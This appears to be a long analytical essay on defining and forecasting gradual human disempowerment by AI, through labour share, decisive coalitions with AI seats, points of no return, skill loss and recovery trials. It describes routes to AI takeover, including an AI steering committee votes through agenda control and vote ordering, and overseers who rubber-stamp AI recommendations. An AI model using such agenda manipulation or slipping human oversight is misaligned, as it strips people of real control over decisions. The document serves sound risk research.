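US consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and Kulveit and colleagues treat this as a sign that human wants drive most of the economy. In their view, almost all activity could go towards AI operations in an advanced stage of disempowerment, such as building more computing infrastructure. Household consumption would then be a small share of GDP. Statistical offices already measure this share, so a forecaster could ask whether it will fall below 10%. But the share would also be low if people chose to invest most of their income, and the figure alone would not show whether people had made that choice.

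Official figures record who pays, which can differ from who decides. If an AI agent does a family's shopping, the purchases still count as consumer spending. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring unsupervised AI spending directly, but that measure depends on what counts as supervision. Suppose the members of a household spend $1,000 a month. They approve $300 of purchases one by one, choose only the categories for another $500, and let an AI agent decide how to spend the remaining $200. If only individual approval counts as supervision, humans direct 30% of the spending. If choosing a category is enough, they direct 80%, and if setting the total budget is enough, they direct all of it.

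A resolvable question would have to choose one of these rules and require a regular survey or a sample of payment records. It would also need a baseline, since firms already let algorithms make some trading and logistics decisions. Without a baseline, a forecaster might count long-established software as a new loss of human control.

### Who makes the corporate decisions

The share of major corporate decisions made by AI is closer to what people mean by influence than any of the financial measures, but it is the hardest to measure. A question might cover decisions on acquisitions, chief executives and the closure of large sites at the world's 500 largest listed companies. Company records would show that human directors voted on nearly all of these decisions, so AI would be counted as making almost none, even if the directors approved whatever their AI adviser recommended.

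Surveys of AI use are the closest existing data. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that generative AI assisted with 1.3% to 5.4% of US work hours in late 2024. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected 10.1% in 2030 and 40% in 2050. The resolution criteria for 2030 relied on a later version of the St. Louis Fed study, or on a substitute chosen by a panel of experts if nobody ran one. The question can therefore be resolved, but the answer would measure only how much people use AI.

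David Krueger, a co-author of the original paper on gradual disempowerment, objects in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many proposed measures fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. A commenter on the post compares AI to a piano, which lets a composer write music that would be impossible with the voice alone. A high rate of AI use could therefore mean that people have more control than before.

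Krueger suggests adding other evidence to measures of adoption. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job, ask them whether they feel disempowered, or test whether people can predict what a system will do. On this account, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who picks from whatever an image generator produces. Another option is to use a mathematical definition of power, such as one that measures roughly how well an agent could achieve a wide range of possible goals from its present position. Krueger cautions that such definitions can mislead. Someone with a remote control for the universe has little power if they don't know what the buttons do, and an owner who can't understand their AI manager may be in a similar position.

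His most useful suggestion for forecasting is to send human overseers cases that they ought to reject and count how many they catch. Suppose two company boards each approve 95% of their AI system's recommendations. Researchers then plant 100 bad recommendations with each board, and one catches 80 while the other catches 5. Only the first board is really checking the decisions, even though both have the same approval rate. Researchers could repeat the test every year and set a threshold on the share of bad recommendations caught.

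Another commenter notes that planted errors would mostly reveal failures that are easy to anticipate. Overseers may also spot a problem but respond too slowly, or not act because they fear legal liability. Companies would have to let researchers run the test on real decisions, and many would probably refuse. Interviews and self-reports are easier to arrange, but people can be wrong about how much power they have.

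### Why no cut-off has a good justification

The labour share is the best basis for forecasts because it has a long official record and Karger and colleagues have already written workable resolution criteria for it. While it stays near its present level, employers still need people, which counts against the economic part of the argument for gradual disempowerment. A very low share is less informative because people might still own the capital and control how it is used. The labour share also doesn't measure voting and other political power, or whether people could later raise the share again.

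None of these sources gives a reason to prefer one threshold to another. Kulveit and colleagues say that research is still needed on the levels at which human influence becomes "critically compromised". In Restrepo's formula, nothing special happens at 20%, 10% or 5% as the labour share approaches zero.

The growth models also suggest that no single threshold would work for every economy. Two economies could both have a labour share of 5% but lose very different amounts of output if everyone stopped working. In Restrepo's, computers can do all the work, so output would fall by 5%. In the economy with an essential physical task, β is 0.05 and the 5% goes to people whom no machine can replace, so output would fall to zero. Workers in the second economy could still force a government or a company to negotiate, while those in the first, in Restrepo's phrase, "would not be missed". Kulveit and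 colleagues' argument depends on this difference, which the labour share does not measure.

Any cut-off is partly arbitrary, but forecasters can make the choice matter less by giving the probabilities that the labour share will be below 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% by each date, rather than a single median. Readers who disagree about where disempowerment begins could then use the same forecast and see how much their disagreement changes the estimate.

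## Thresholds on the human share of political decisions

A vote has a natural cut-off because deciding takes a majority, whereas no level of the labour share marks the point at which workers lose their power. If AI systems gain a say in political decisions, a forecaster can ask whether the humans involved could still decide a matter on their own. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) express this idea mathematically in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the US policy research organisation RAND. Their model describes influence in terms of the groups that are able to decide.

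### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux's model uses social choice theory, which studies how an electorate, legislature or committee can reach coherent collective decisions from its members' preferences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). They add AI systems to these groups and examine how the balance of power changes.

A decisive coalition is a group of decision-makers that can settle a collective choice whatever the others want. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that stops being decisive if any member leaves. Every decisive coalition contains at least one minimal coalition, so a list of the minimal ones is enough to work out who can decide.

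Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures. The distribution of decisive coalitions shows which groups can determine a decision. The size of the minimal decisive coalitions shows how few decision-makers are enough to do so, and their composition shows how many of those decision-makers are human. Because the measures apply to many kinds of decision-making, researchers could use them to compare parts of society and to notice when the loss of human influence speeds up.

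### A committee of five

Suppose a committee has five seats and decides by majority, so any three members can settle a matter. The ten possible groups of three are the minimal decisive coalitions. The five groups of four and the full committee are also decisive, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. If AI systems replace some of the human members, these totals stay the same, but some of the coalitions now include AI systems.

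| AI seats | Human share of seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed minimal coalitions | All-AI minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

On a five-seat committee that decides by majority vote, three humans can pass a measure without the two AIs. If an AI replaces one of the humans, the human share of seats falls only from 60% to 40%, but this crosses the threshold because the three AIs can then decide alone and the two humans need an AI's vote to pass anything.

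The average human share of a minimal coalition would hide this change in who can decide. Each member belongs to six of the ten minimal coalitions, so the average equals the human share of seats and falls with it from 60% to 40%. A forecaster would have to ask whether any minimal coalition is entirely human.

Averages across committees have the same problem. Suppose a country has 100 such committees and humans hold 60% of all the seats. If every committee has three human members, humans can decide alone in all 100. If 60 committees are entirely human and 40 entirely AI, humans can decide alone in only 60. A national threshold on the share of seats would not distinguish between these two cases.

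The AIs' power also depends on whether they vote together. Suppose a committee has two humans and three AIs, and both humans want a proposal to pass. If each AI independently supports it with a probability of one half, the humans get the one extra vote they need 87.5% of the time. If the AIs are copies of one model and always vote alike, the humans win only 50% of the time. The second case is worth taking seriously because, according to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a few companies and models will probably dominate at first, so a handful of systems could in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make.

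### Three routes

The first of three ways Moon and Boudreaux say AI can erode human agency is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people hold decision-making roles. For example, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) considers a community that cedes its tax policy to an automated system. A forecaster could count this decision as lost because no person sets the tax rates, or as still under human control if a human legislature can cancel the arrangement. Resolution criteria would have to cover both the body that makes a decision and the bodies that can overrule it.

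The second route is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the deciding group and no human has to leave. If a committee of five people adds up to four AIs, the humans can still decide alone. With five AIs, neither side has a majority. With six, the AIs can decide alone, although all five humans still have their seats and votes.

The third is agenda control, in which an AI has no vote but shapes the options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI left out.

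Control of the agenda can make a count of seats misleading, even when humans hold all of them. Suppose five people must choose one of 40 plans for a city's transport system. Every minimal coalition is entirely human, but an AI adviser first cuts the list to three. All five people would have preferred plan 17, which isn't on the shortlist, so they vote unanimously for plan 4.

An AI can even control the result without hiding anything, if it sets the order of the votes. Suppose the five people have three options, X, Y and Z. Two members prefer X to Y and Y to Z, two prefer Y to Z and Z to X, and one prefers Z to X and X to Y. If everyone votes for the option they prefer, X beats Y by 3 to 2, Y beats Z by 4 to 1, and Z beats X by 3 to 2. The committee first votes on two of the options and then compares the winner with the third. Whichever option comes last wins, so the AI can choose the result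 by choosing the order, even though humans see every option and cast every vote.

A human chair could do the same. The example shows that the composition of the voting group isn't enough to establish that humans have power over the outcome. It doesn't show that an AI which helps with the agenda always has that power, because many sets of preferences don't produce a cycle like this one.

### The formal end state

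Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices, and they suggest monitoring how far society is from it. The coalition may have several members. If it has only one, that member is a dictator in the technical sense used in *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a mathematical paper on combining the beliefs of a group.

This condition is precise, but it doesn't work as an outcome definition on its own because it leaves out who belongs to the coalition. A committee of five humans that requires unanimity for everything meets the condition without any AI, because its only minimal coalition is the full committee. If five AIs decide by majority instead, there are ten minimal coalitions, so the committee doesn't meet the condition even though no human has a vote. It would meet the condition if the five systems were copies that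 counted as one decision-maker.

Boudreaux describes an end state in which AIs are in control, so a forecaster could require that only one minimal coalition remain and that it include no humans. But this would set the threshold very late. In the five-seat committee, humans can no longer decide alone once AIs hold three seats, when nine of the ten remaining minimal coalitions still include a human. Whether humans could regain that ability is a separate question.

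The size of minimal coalitions matters because power can also pass to a few people. In a podcast episode by Zershaaneh Qureshi, a guest describes companies in which AI systems replace most employees and are loyal to a small group at the top. If one person with an AI staff replaced a committee of five humans, the minimal coalition would shrink from three members to one but remain 100% human. A forecaster would need the coalition's size to estimate whether most people lose control, and its human share to estimate whether humanity as a whole does.

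### Seats and influence

Legislatures, cabinets and courts still consist of people, so a count of formal seats would put the human share at or near 100%. Kulveit and colleagues warn that democratic institutions might keep their outward form while those people lose their influence, in which case the count could stay the same.

Monarchy offers a precedent. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, asks in a podcast interview how kings who began with absolute power ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act. In Britain, a bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, so the monarch formally belongs to every decisive coalition for legislation. But no monarch has refused assent since 1708.

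Human overseers of AI could end up in a similar position if they approve whatever it proposes. A list of decisive coalitions would miss this, and a distinction in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of games, helps explain why. A group's alpha powers are the results it can guarantee. Its actual powers are the exact sets of outcomes that each of its available actions leaves open to others.

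Suppose one committee can order policy X or policy Y, while another can order either or let an AI choose between them. Both committees can guarantee the same results, so their alpha powers are identical. Their actual powers differ because the second committee has an action that leaves the choice open. But actual powers don't show how often the committee uses that action, so it could let the AI choose every time for fifty years and still formally be decisive.

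Speed could make delegation hard to avoid. *AI as Strategist*, which draws on experiments with a few AI models, describes a world in which AI agents trade dozens of strategic moves a day and human decision-makers may become "helpless observers", though it acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal. Counting the seats humans hold would not capture this change. If a government has to answer 30 moves a day and its security committee has time to discuss three, people deliberate on at most 10% of the answers, even if they have authority over all of them.

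*Computer says, “war”?* (2026) considers how existing AI systems could influence a state's decisions on whether and when to go to war. Human leaders would still give the order.

Boudreaux suggests looking at trends in what people do. In the interview, he asks how often humans override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and whether an AI has authority over one task or many. These are better evidence of influence than who holds formal seats, although a low override rate could mean either that officials are careless or that the recommendations are good. Krueger's test with planted bad recommendations could help distinguish the two in government as well as in companies.

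A count of seats can also exaggerate a loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues discuss AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests. Suppose three of the five committee members are AIs that vote exactly as citizens instruct them. The two human members can no longer form a majority, but citizens still control the other three votes. Resolution criteria would have to specify whether an AI seat counts as human when people can instruct and replace the delegate. Someone would also have to check that the delegate follows its instructions, which may be difficult if it is more capable than the people checking.

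### Whether votes still change policy

Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring a different set of political measures: the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security services, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They don't set thresholds for these measures.

Complexity matters because people can't control laws they don't understand. It is also fairly easy to measure, for instance by counting words and cross-references. But tax codes were long and complicated before AI could draft them, and AI could make a long law easier for citizens to follow. A more direct test would be to give legislators a bill they had recently passed and ask them, without AI help, how it applies to particular cases. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people may need AI to review what other AI systems produce. Poor results on this test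 would suggest that dependence, although some legislators would probably do badly on it today.

The role of AI in government is as ambiguous a measure as AI use in companies. The use of AI in the security services is more directly relevant, because it reduces rulers' dependence on human soldiers and police. But governments may keep figures on this secret, so a forecast that relied on them might be impossible to resolve.

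The effect of democratic mechanisms is closest to what most people mean by political influence. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a government carries out a policy if voters support it at the ballot, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the probability that it does so if they reject it. The effect of the vote is

*E* = *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>.

If the government carries out 70% of the policies that voters support and 20% of those they reject, *E* is 50 percentage points. If the figures are 70% and 68%, *E* is 2 points, and the vote makes almost no difference. Checking whether policy agrees with public opinion wouldn't show whether votes affect policy, because a government could ignore every vote and still often do what people want.

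The comparison has to be between similar cases, since policies that voters support may also be cheaper or easier to carry out. Researchers could compare places where a proposal narrowly passed with places where it narrowly failed, though this would require many close votes. *E* could also be low for reasons unrelated to AI, such as court rulings or public debt, so a forecast could ask about a change from today, such as whether *E* will fall to less than a fifth of its present value in most of the world's large democracies.

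Agenda control is a problem for this measure too. If AI systems wrote every proposal on the ballot, voters could have a large effect on which proposals became law but no effect on their content. Researchers would also need to know who could put an option on the ballot and whether those people relied on AI to think of it.

### Data and minimum levels

Moon and Boudreaux note that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. Some related figures are available, but they do not measure this erosion. For example, Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, has reached 1.5 million users.

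Democracy indices are also of limited help. The Varieties of Democracy project tracks how democratic countries are, not how much of their decision-making depends on AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The AI Power Disparity Index* argues for an aggregate index of the power differences that AI creates, but this is a proposal rather than an existing series. Boudreaux says that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. These audits would still have to be combined with evidence of how institutions use the models.

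Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers develop tests for these effects. They also recommend that organisations track the human composition of decisive coalitions over time and check whether they could restore human decision-making if needed. For high-stakes areas such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure, they recommend that policymakers consider a minimum level of human presence in decisive coalitions, based on what legitimacy and reversibility require in each area. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat coalition composition as one dimension of AI risk.

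The committee example shows why the level matters. Suppose AIs hold three of the five seats, and a new rule requires every winning majority to include at least one human. The two humans can then block a proposal if both refuse to support it. If the rule requires two humans, either of them can block it alone.

Under both rules, however, the humans still need an AI's vote to pass anything. They could stop the committee from giving an AI system more authority, but they couldn't withdraw authority it already had unless an AI voted with them. To withdraw it alone, they would need a third seat or a rule that let them act without a majority. Resolution criteria must therefore specify whether humans count as disempowered when they can no longer make a decision themselves, or only when they can no longer block one.

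## Requiring the loss of control to be permanent

The two humans left on the five-seat committee can no longer decide anything alone, but a government might replace one of the AIs with a person next year. A loss of control that people can undo is not an existential catastrophe, so a forecaster may want to count only a permanent loss. A temporary fall in human influence, such as the one Jedlička expects, would then not count. The requirement also moves the date of the outcome to the point of no return, which is 2060 in the invented history.

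### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Kokotajlo argues for dating even a takeover this way. He thinks the important date is the day people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so, which may come years before any AI holds political power. He was thinking of career plans, since a plan that takes fifteen years to produce results is useless if that day comes in ten.

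In one of his examples, which is close to gradual disempowerment, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development or keeping them out of positions of power. In another, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that governments can't take the risk seriously. The labour share and the number of human legislators could look normal in both cases.

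However, Kokotajlo's definition is about the influence of a fairly small group. Safety researchers could lose their influence while voters could still reverse course later for their own reasons. A forecast about humanity should depend on whether any realistic human effort could still succeed. He also allows that influence may decline over several years and that the decline may have already begun, so there may be no single day to forecast.

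*Disempowerment spirals* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) explains why the point of no return tends to come early. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens the ability to respond to that same threat. For example, a criminal organisation taking over a city intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, which makes its next gain easier. At some stage the city can no longer recover without outside help, although it still has courts, a budget and honest officials. A country at war may also lose the factories it needs to make weapons long before it loses its territory.

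They concede that people usually can't pinpoint this threshold in practice. A spiral can also have several thresholds, each for a different degree of permanent loss. For example, people might become unable to run the financial system without AI but still be able to replace their governments. An outcome definition that includes permanence therefore has to state which power people can't recover.

### Present agency and the chance of recovery

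A measure of people's present influence can't locate the point of no return, because that point depends on what they could do later. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki use two quantities. One is the present level of human agency, meaning people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The other, *Q*, is the probability that humanity avoids a permanent loss of agency, given that a specified process is under way.

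A country can have low present agency and a high *Q*, or the reverse. Suppose one country hands nearly all its administration to AI for five years but keeps its trained staff and a working alternative. Its present agency might be 0.2 on the Sienickis' scale from 0 to 1, and its *Q* might be 95%. Suppose another country still makes most decisions itself but has stopped training officials and closed the offices that could cancel its AI contracts. Its present agency might be 0.7 and its *Q* only 40%. With a threshold of 0.5 on present agency, the first country would count as disempowered and the second as safe.

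A forecast also needs the probability that the process starts. If *F* is the widespread transfer of government decisions to AI, the probability of permanent loss by this route is

*P*(*F*) × (1 − *Q*).

With *P*(*F*) at 40% and *Q* at 75%, this comes to 10%. The probability of a permanent loss without *F* has to be added separately. If *F* is a sudden catastrophe, a forecaster who estimates only the chance of a disaster and the chance of recovering from it leaves out gradual disempowerment.

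*Q* alone can also give the wrong impression of a policy. Suppose a new law prevents mostly reversible cases, so that *P*(*F*) falls from 40% to 18% and the probability of permanent loss falls from 10% to 8%. The world is safer, but *Q* drops from 75% to about 56% because the remaining cases are harder to reverse. For this reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends looking at the total risk.

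A low *Q* doesn't mean that the outcome has occurred, because people sometimes recover against the odds. A long period without recovery doesn't show that the loss is permanent either. Poland ceased to exist as an independent state in 1795 and returned in 1918, so an observer who called the loss permanent in 1900, after 105 years without recovery, would have been wrong. The Sienickis advise anyone who measures failure to recover by a certain date to describe the result in those terms. Calling the loss irreversible requires evidence about what would keep every realistic route to recovery closed.

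### A model of lost skills

One thing that could close those routes is a loss of skill, since officials who have forgotten how to do a job can't easily take it back from an AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two quantities that run from 0 to 1: human skill, *H*, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, *D*. Skill changes at the rate

*dH*/*dt* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

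The first part is learning from the tasks people still do themselves, which is faster when they already have some skill. α sets the speed of learning, and ε, which is 0.01, allows for a little relearning from nothing. The second part is forgetting, at a rate β, which increases with delegation. In another equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own skill and when others are delegating too.

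When *K* is below 1, the model has two stable states, to which people return after a small disturbance. In one they have full skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they have no skill and delegate everything. A dividing line runs through a saddle point, an unstable balance between the two states. People who start on one side of the line drift towards full skill, and those on the other side drift towards dependence. If the model were right, that line would be a point of no return with an exact location.

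Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people, with some random variation, at 50 levels of AI capability (*K*). Average skill stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. They put the critical level at about 0.85, where skill fell most steeply, and found values between 0.82 and 0.92 with other settings. Without random variation, the skilled state in their equations stays stable until *K* reaches 1. The simulated collapse happens at a lower *K* because chance fluctuations push people across the dividing line.

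Recovery is slow in this model because people with little skill have little to build on. Even without delegating, someone with no skill learns at a rate of 0.01α, while someone with half of full skill learns about 25 times as fast. People with no skill also have the strongest incentive to keep delegating, because the gap between their skill and the AI's is widest.

It is harder to accept the paper's claim that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Under the paper's equation, people who delegate nothing take about 4.6/α years to go from no skill to half, where α is the yearly learning rate. That is about 350 years at the rate of 0.013 that the team fitted to school mathematics scores from 15 countries. But the same fit gives a forgetting rate of 0.004 a year, so a decade of complete delegation would remove only about 4% of people's skill. People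 might forget other skills faster, but they might also relearn those faster.

Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their model's decay rates but not its two stable states or its threshold, which they call a hypothesis. They took the rates from studies of people who had relied on a tool and then worked without it. Students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17% lower than a control group on unaided exams, and experienced endoscopists became 21% less likely to detect precancerous growths after 12 weeks with AI. Each rate comes from a single measured decline, which simpler models of forgetting could fit equally well. Those models predict that skill returns towards its old level once people stop using AI, so a long study that took AI away could distinguish them from Park and colleagues' model.

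The paper's critical level would make a poor threshold for a forecast in any case. The paper compares AI with human experts on four tests and places GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, just past the critical level. A lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result reduces that to 0.83, just short of the level, so the date of the point of no return would depend on a dispute about one exam. Skill is also different from power, since people who can't do long division still decide when to use a calculator.

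### Counting a fall in expected value

Another approach avoids having to know what will happen forever. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, consider a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because if humanity later escaped and recovered, the loss of potential would not have been permanent. But people would have the same reasons to prevent it as any other existential catastrophe, so it seems wrong to leave it out.

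Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the takeover leaves a 2% chance of escape. Expected value drops from 100 to 2 on the day of the takeover, so the catastrophe dates from that day whatever happens later. If the regime then closes the last escape route, expected value drops from 2 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 2 to 100. They call this rise an existential eucatastrophe, and it doesn't cancel the earlier catastrophe.

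A slow process fits this definition badly because it may contain no single event that is large enough. If expected value falls by 10% in each of five decades, the total loss is 41%, but no decade accounts for more than 10 percentage points of it. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses a version that compares expected value at two dates to see whether a large fraction has been lost in between. This version would work better here because a forecaster could set the dates decades apart.

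In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) points to a different problem. If expected value depends on what people believe, bad news can lower it even when nothing has happened to humanity. For example, astronomers might discover that the universe is much smaller than they had thought. He adds that the definition would need a standard for whose beliefs count, such as what someone would conclude after six months of thought. He doesn't try to settle either issue.

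Greaves examines a similar case that is closer to disempowerment. A dictatorship takes over the world and uses AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Other people still hope to overthrow it, and may later learn the truth. If a catastrophe is whatever makes the future look much worse, that discovery counts as one. Greaves would rather count only the takeover, and suggests asking what an event would cause instead of what it would reveal. Learning that the dictatorship is permanent doesn't make it so, just as measuring the universe doesn't shrink it. In the invented history, people might realise only in 2075 that they had passed the point of no return, but under this causal definition the loss would still date from 2060.

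This seems to answer the worry about bad news, but people would still have to agree on values. Greaves accepts either 50% or 90% as a "large fraction". With the lower figure, someone who thinks a future run by AI would be 70% as good as one run by humans would not call it a catastrophe, but someone who thinks it would be worthless would, even if they agreed on every fact about who controls what. A forecast of gradual disempowerment can avoid this disagreement by defining the loss in terms of control instead of value. It could date the loss to when the probability that humans will regain, say, half of all control within a century falls below 5%.

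Some such cut-off is unavoidable, because a strict reading of "permanent" excludes nearly everything. As Greaves notes, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore even an extinct humanity. But official statistics don't include the probability of recovery, so a resolvable question needs to use something observable instead.

### A minimum duration

The simplest substitute for permanence is a minimum duration. A question could ask whether the human share of control will stay below a threshold for 25 consecutive years. The million-year clause in the 2023 study is an extreme rule of this kind, but 25 years is at least short enough for someone to check.

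How much a wait reveals depends on how quickly people would recover if they could. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that a loss is permanent. If it isn't, people have some constant chance of recovering each year. The forecaster should then become more confident that the loss is permanent as the years pass:

| Yearly chance of recovery if the loss is reversible | Probability that it is permanent after 25 years | After 100 years |
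|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 99% |
| 1% | 56% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 51% | 52% |

If societies usually recover quickly, 25 years without a recovery is considerable evidence that the loss of control is permanent, but if recovery usually takes centuries, it is almost none. No society has tried to recover from disempowerment by AI, so forecasters have little basis for estimating how long recovery would take.

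The rule also delays the answer. In the invented history, the human share falls to half in 2050, so under a 25-year rule with a 50% threshold, the answer becomes "yes" in 2075, fifteen years after the point of no return. With a 10% threshold, it becomes "yes" in 2105. If the time window closes at the end of 2100, even a complete loss of control can't count if it begins after 2075.

A more basic problem is that how long a loss of control lasts doesn't show whether people are unable to take control back or just don't want to. Citizens might be happy with an AI-run tax system and keep it for 30 years, even though they could replace it within a month.

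### Trial reversals

Trying to take back control would show whether the loss could be reversed. For example, a tax authority could switch off its AI systems for 30 days a year and have its staff do the work. The resolution criteria would set the tasks, the amount of notice and the standard for passing, such as collecting 95% of the usual revenue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists the chance of restoring essential functions after a disruption among the quantities that researchers can study now, provided they specify the conditions.

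The same paper cautions that results from local exercises don't automatically carry over to a whole civilisation, partly because organisations depend on shared resources. Suppose 100 hospitals each pass a trial of working without AI, each in a different month, by borrowing doctors from the others. Each result is genuine, but if all the hospitals had to stop using AI at once, none would have doctors to lend.

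Trials are also short, and a company can manage without AI for a month if its customers know that normal service will return. To go back to human decisions for good, it would have to compete indefinitely with companies that still used AI. According to Kulveit and colleagues, that competition is why people lose control in the first place, so a trial may leave out the main obstacle to recovery. A trial that bound every competitor would be more informative but much harder to arrange.

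People who fail a trial might still manage the work after two years of training, so it would help to record how long people need to restore human decision-making, as well as whether they pass. If that time rose from a week to a year and then to a decade over successive trials, it would be much better evidence of an approaching point of no return than a single failure.

Regular trials would probably also make the outcome less likely. In simulations by Park and colleagues with AI capability at 0.90, average skill rose from 0.13 to 0.35 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, and from 0.16 to 0.31 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks without it. These figures come from the same unproven model, but practice generally preserves skill. Countries that agree to trials may therefore be safer than those that refuse, and their results would make the world look safer than it is.

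### Audits and power that nobody uses

Audits are cheaper because nothing has to be switched off. Moon and Boudreaux's advice that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making leaves open what to check. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt divide the ability to respond to a threat into reasoning, implementation and coordination, which suggests what an auditor could look for:

- Does anyone outside the AI system understand its work well enough to notice a problem?
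- Are there enough trained people, and the equipment and legal authority they need, to take over?
- Could the organisations involved act together, if none can afford to act alone?

An average score would be misleading, since a government that does well on two of these but can't coordinate still can't act. Auditors would also have to look for hidden connections, such as a backup payment system that runs on the same data centres as the AI it is meant to replace.

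Formal authority is a particularly unreliable sign of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes a nominal right to withdraw a delegated task from the practical ability to do so. A pensions ministry may own its computers and have the legal right to turn them off, but no minister will order this if the ministry has no other way to pay pensions.

The main objection to audits appears in a comment on the forum version of *Disempowerment spirals*. The commenter argues that nobody can tell whether an organisation can do something until it tries, so people may notice their disempowerment only when they attempt something important and fail, by which time it is too late. The commenter compares this to a failing bank, which weakens slowly and then collapses suddenly. A bank that can't repay its depositors may look sound for years if few of them ask for their money.

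Others in the discussion trust people to react in time. One says that governments paid little attention to airport security before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then overreacted. This commenter worries more about a threat that does all its damage in a single day than about one that builds up. The point is fair for visible harm, but gradual disempowerment might not cause any for a long time. Another commenter observes that disempowerment can feel like gaining power, as when someone types a short instruction and receives a finished video or research report, although the AI has supplied nearly all the content. People are unlikely to resist a change that seems to help them.

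Small, regular trials are a partial answer, because they make people use a power before they urgently need it. They work better in a tax office or a hospital than for the most important powers. A country can't rehearse withdrawing all AI from its army, or banning it from the economy, without taking most of the risks of doing so. For those powers, an auditor's opinion may be the only evidence until there is a crisis.

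Resolution criteria therefore need a rule for cases in which nobody has tried to take control back. If only a failed attempt counts as a "yes", a population that has lost all power but is too contented to try to regain it will count as being in control. If a long period without an attempt also counts, the question can resolve "yes" for a society that could take back control whenever it wanted to.

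## Letting informed judges decide whether it has happened

If a society has never tried to take control back from AI, there is no failed attempt to cite as evidence, but an informed observer might still be able to tell whether its people are in charge. A forecaster can therefore count the outcome as having occurred if a named group of judges look at the evidence and agree that it has.

### The case for judgement

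People can often recognise a shift in power that no single statistic captures. Historians agree that Henry VIII had far more power than Charles III, although bills needed royal assent under both kings. They judge this by looking at who started wars, who dismissed ministers and whose wishes everyone else had to take into account.

Judges could weigh evidence about AI in the same way. Suppose two countries both have a labour share of 10% and an entirely human parliament. In one, shareholders have dismissed several AI managers in the past year, and parliament has rewritten a budget that an AI drafted. In the other, nobody has overruled an AI system for twenty years, and no official can explain how the budget works. The two countries would be classified the same way under thresholds for labour share and human seats in parliament, but most people who knew these facts would say that only the second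 had lost control.

Karger and colleagues, writing about existential risk in 2022, described a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve rigorously. Using judges to resolve a question gives up some rigour so that the question can be about power directly.

Question writers usually try to avoid leaving the outcome to judges. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, advise writers to leave "little room for discretion". They recommend a clairvoyance test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who saw the future perfectly could say for certain whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does badly on this test, and the guidelines suggest replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether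 the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050. "Will humanity lose control to AI?" also does badly on the test.

However, a question about what judges will say can pass the test. A clairvoyant might not know exactly when humanity loses control, but could read a panel's votes in 2100. "Control" is still vague, but the judges apply it to events they can see, so the question writer doesn't have to anticipate every case.

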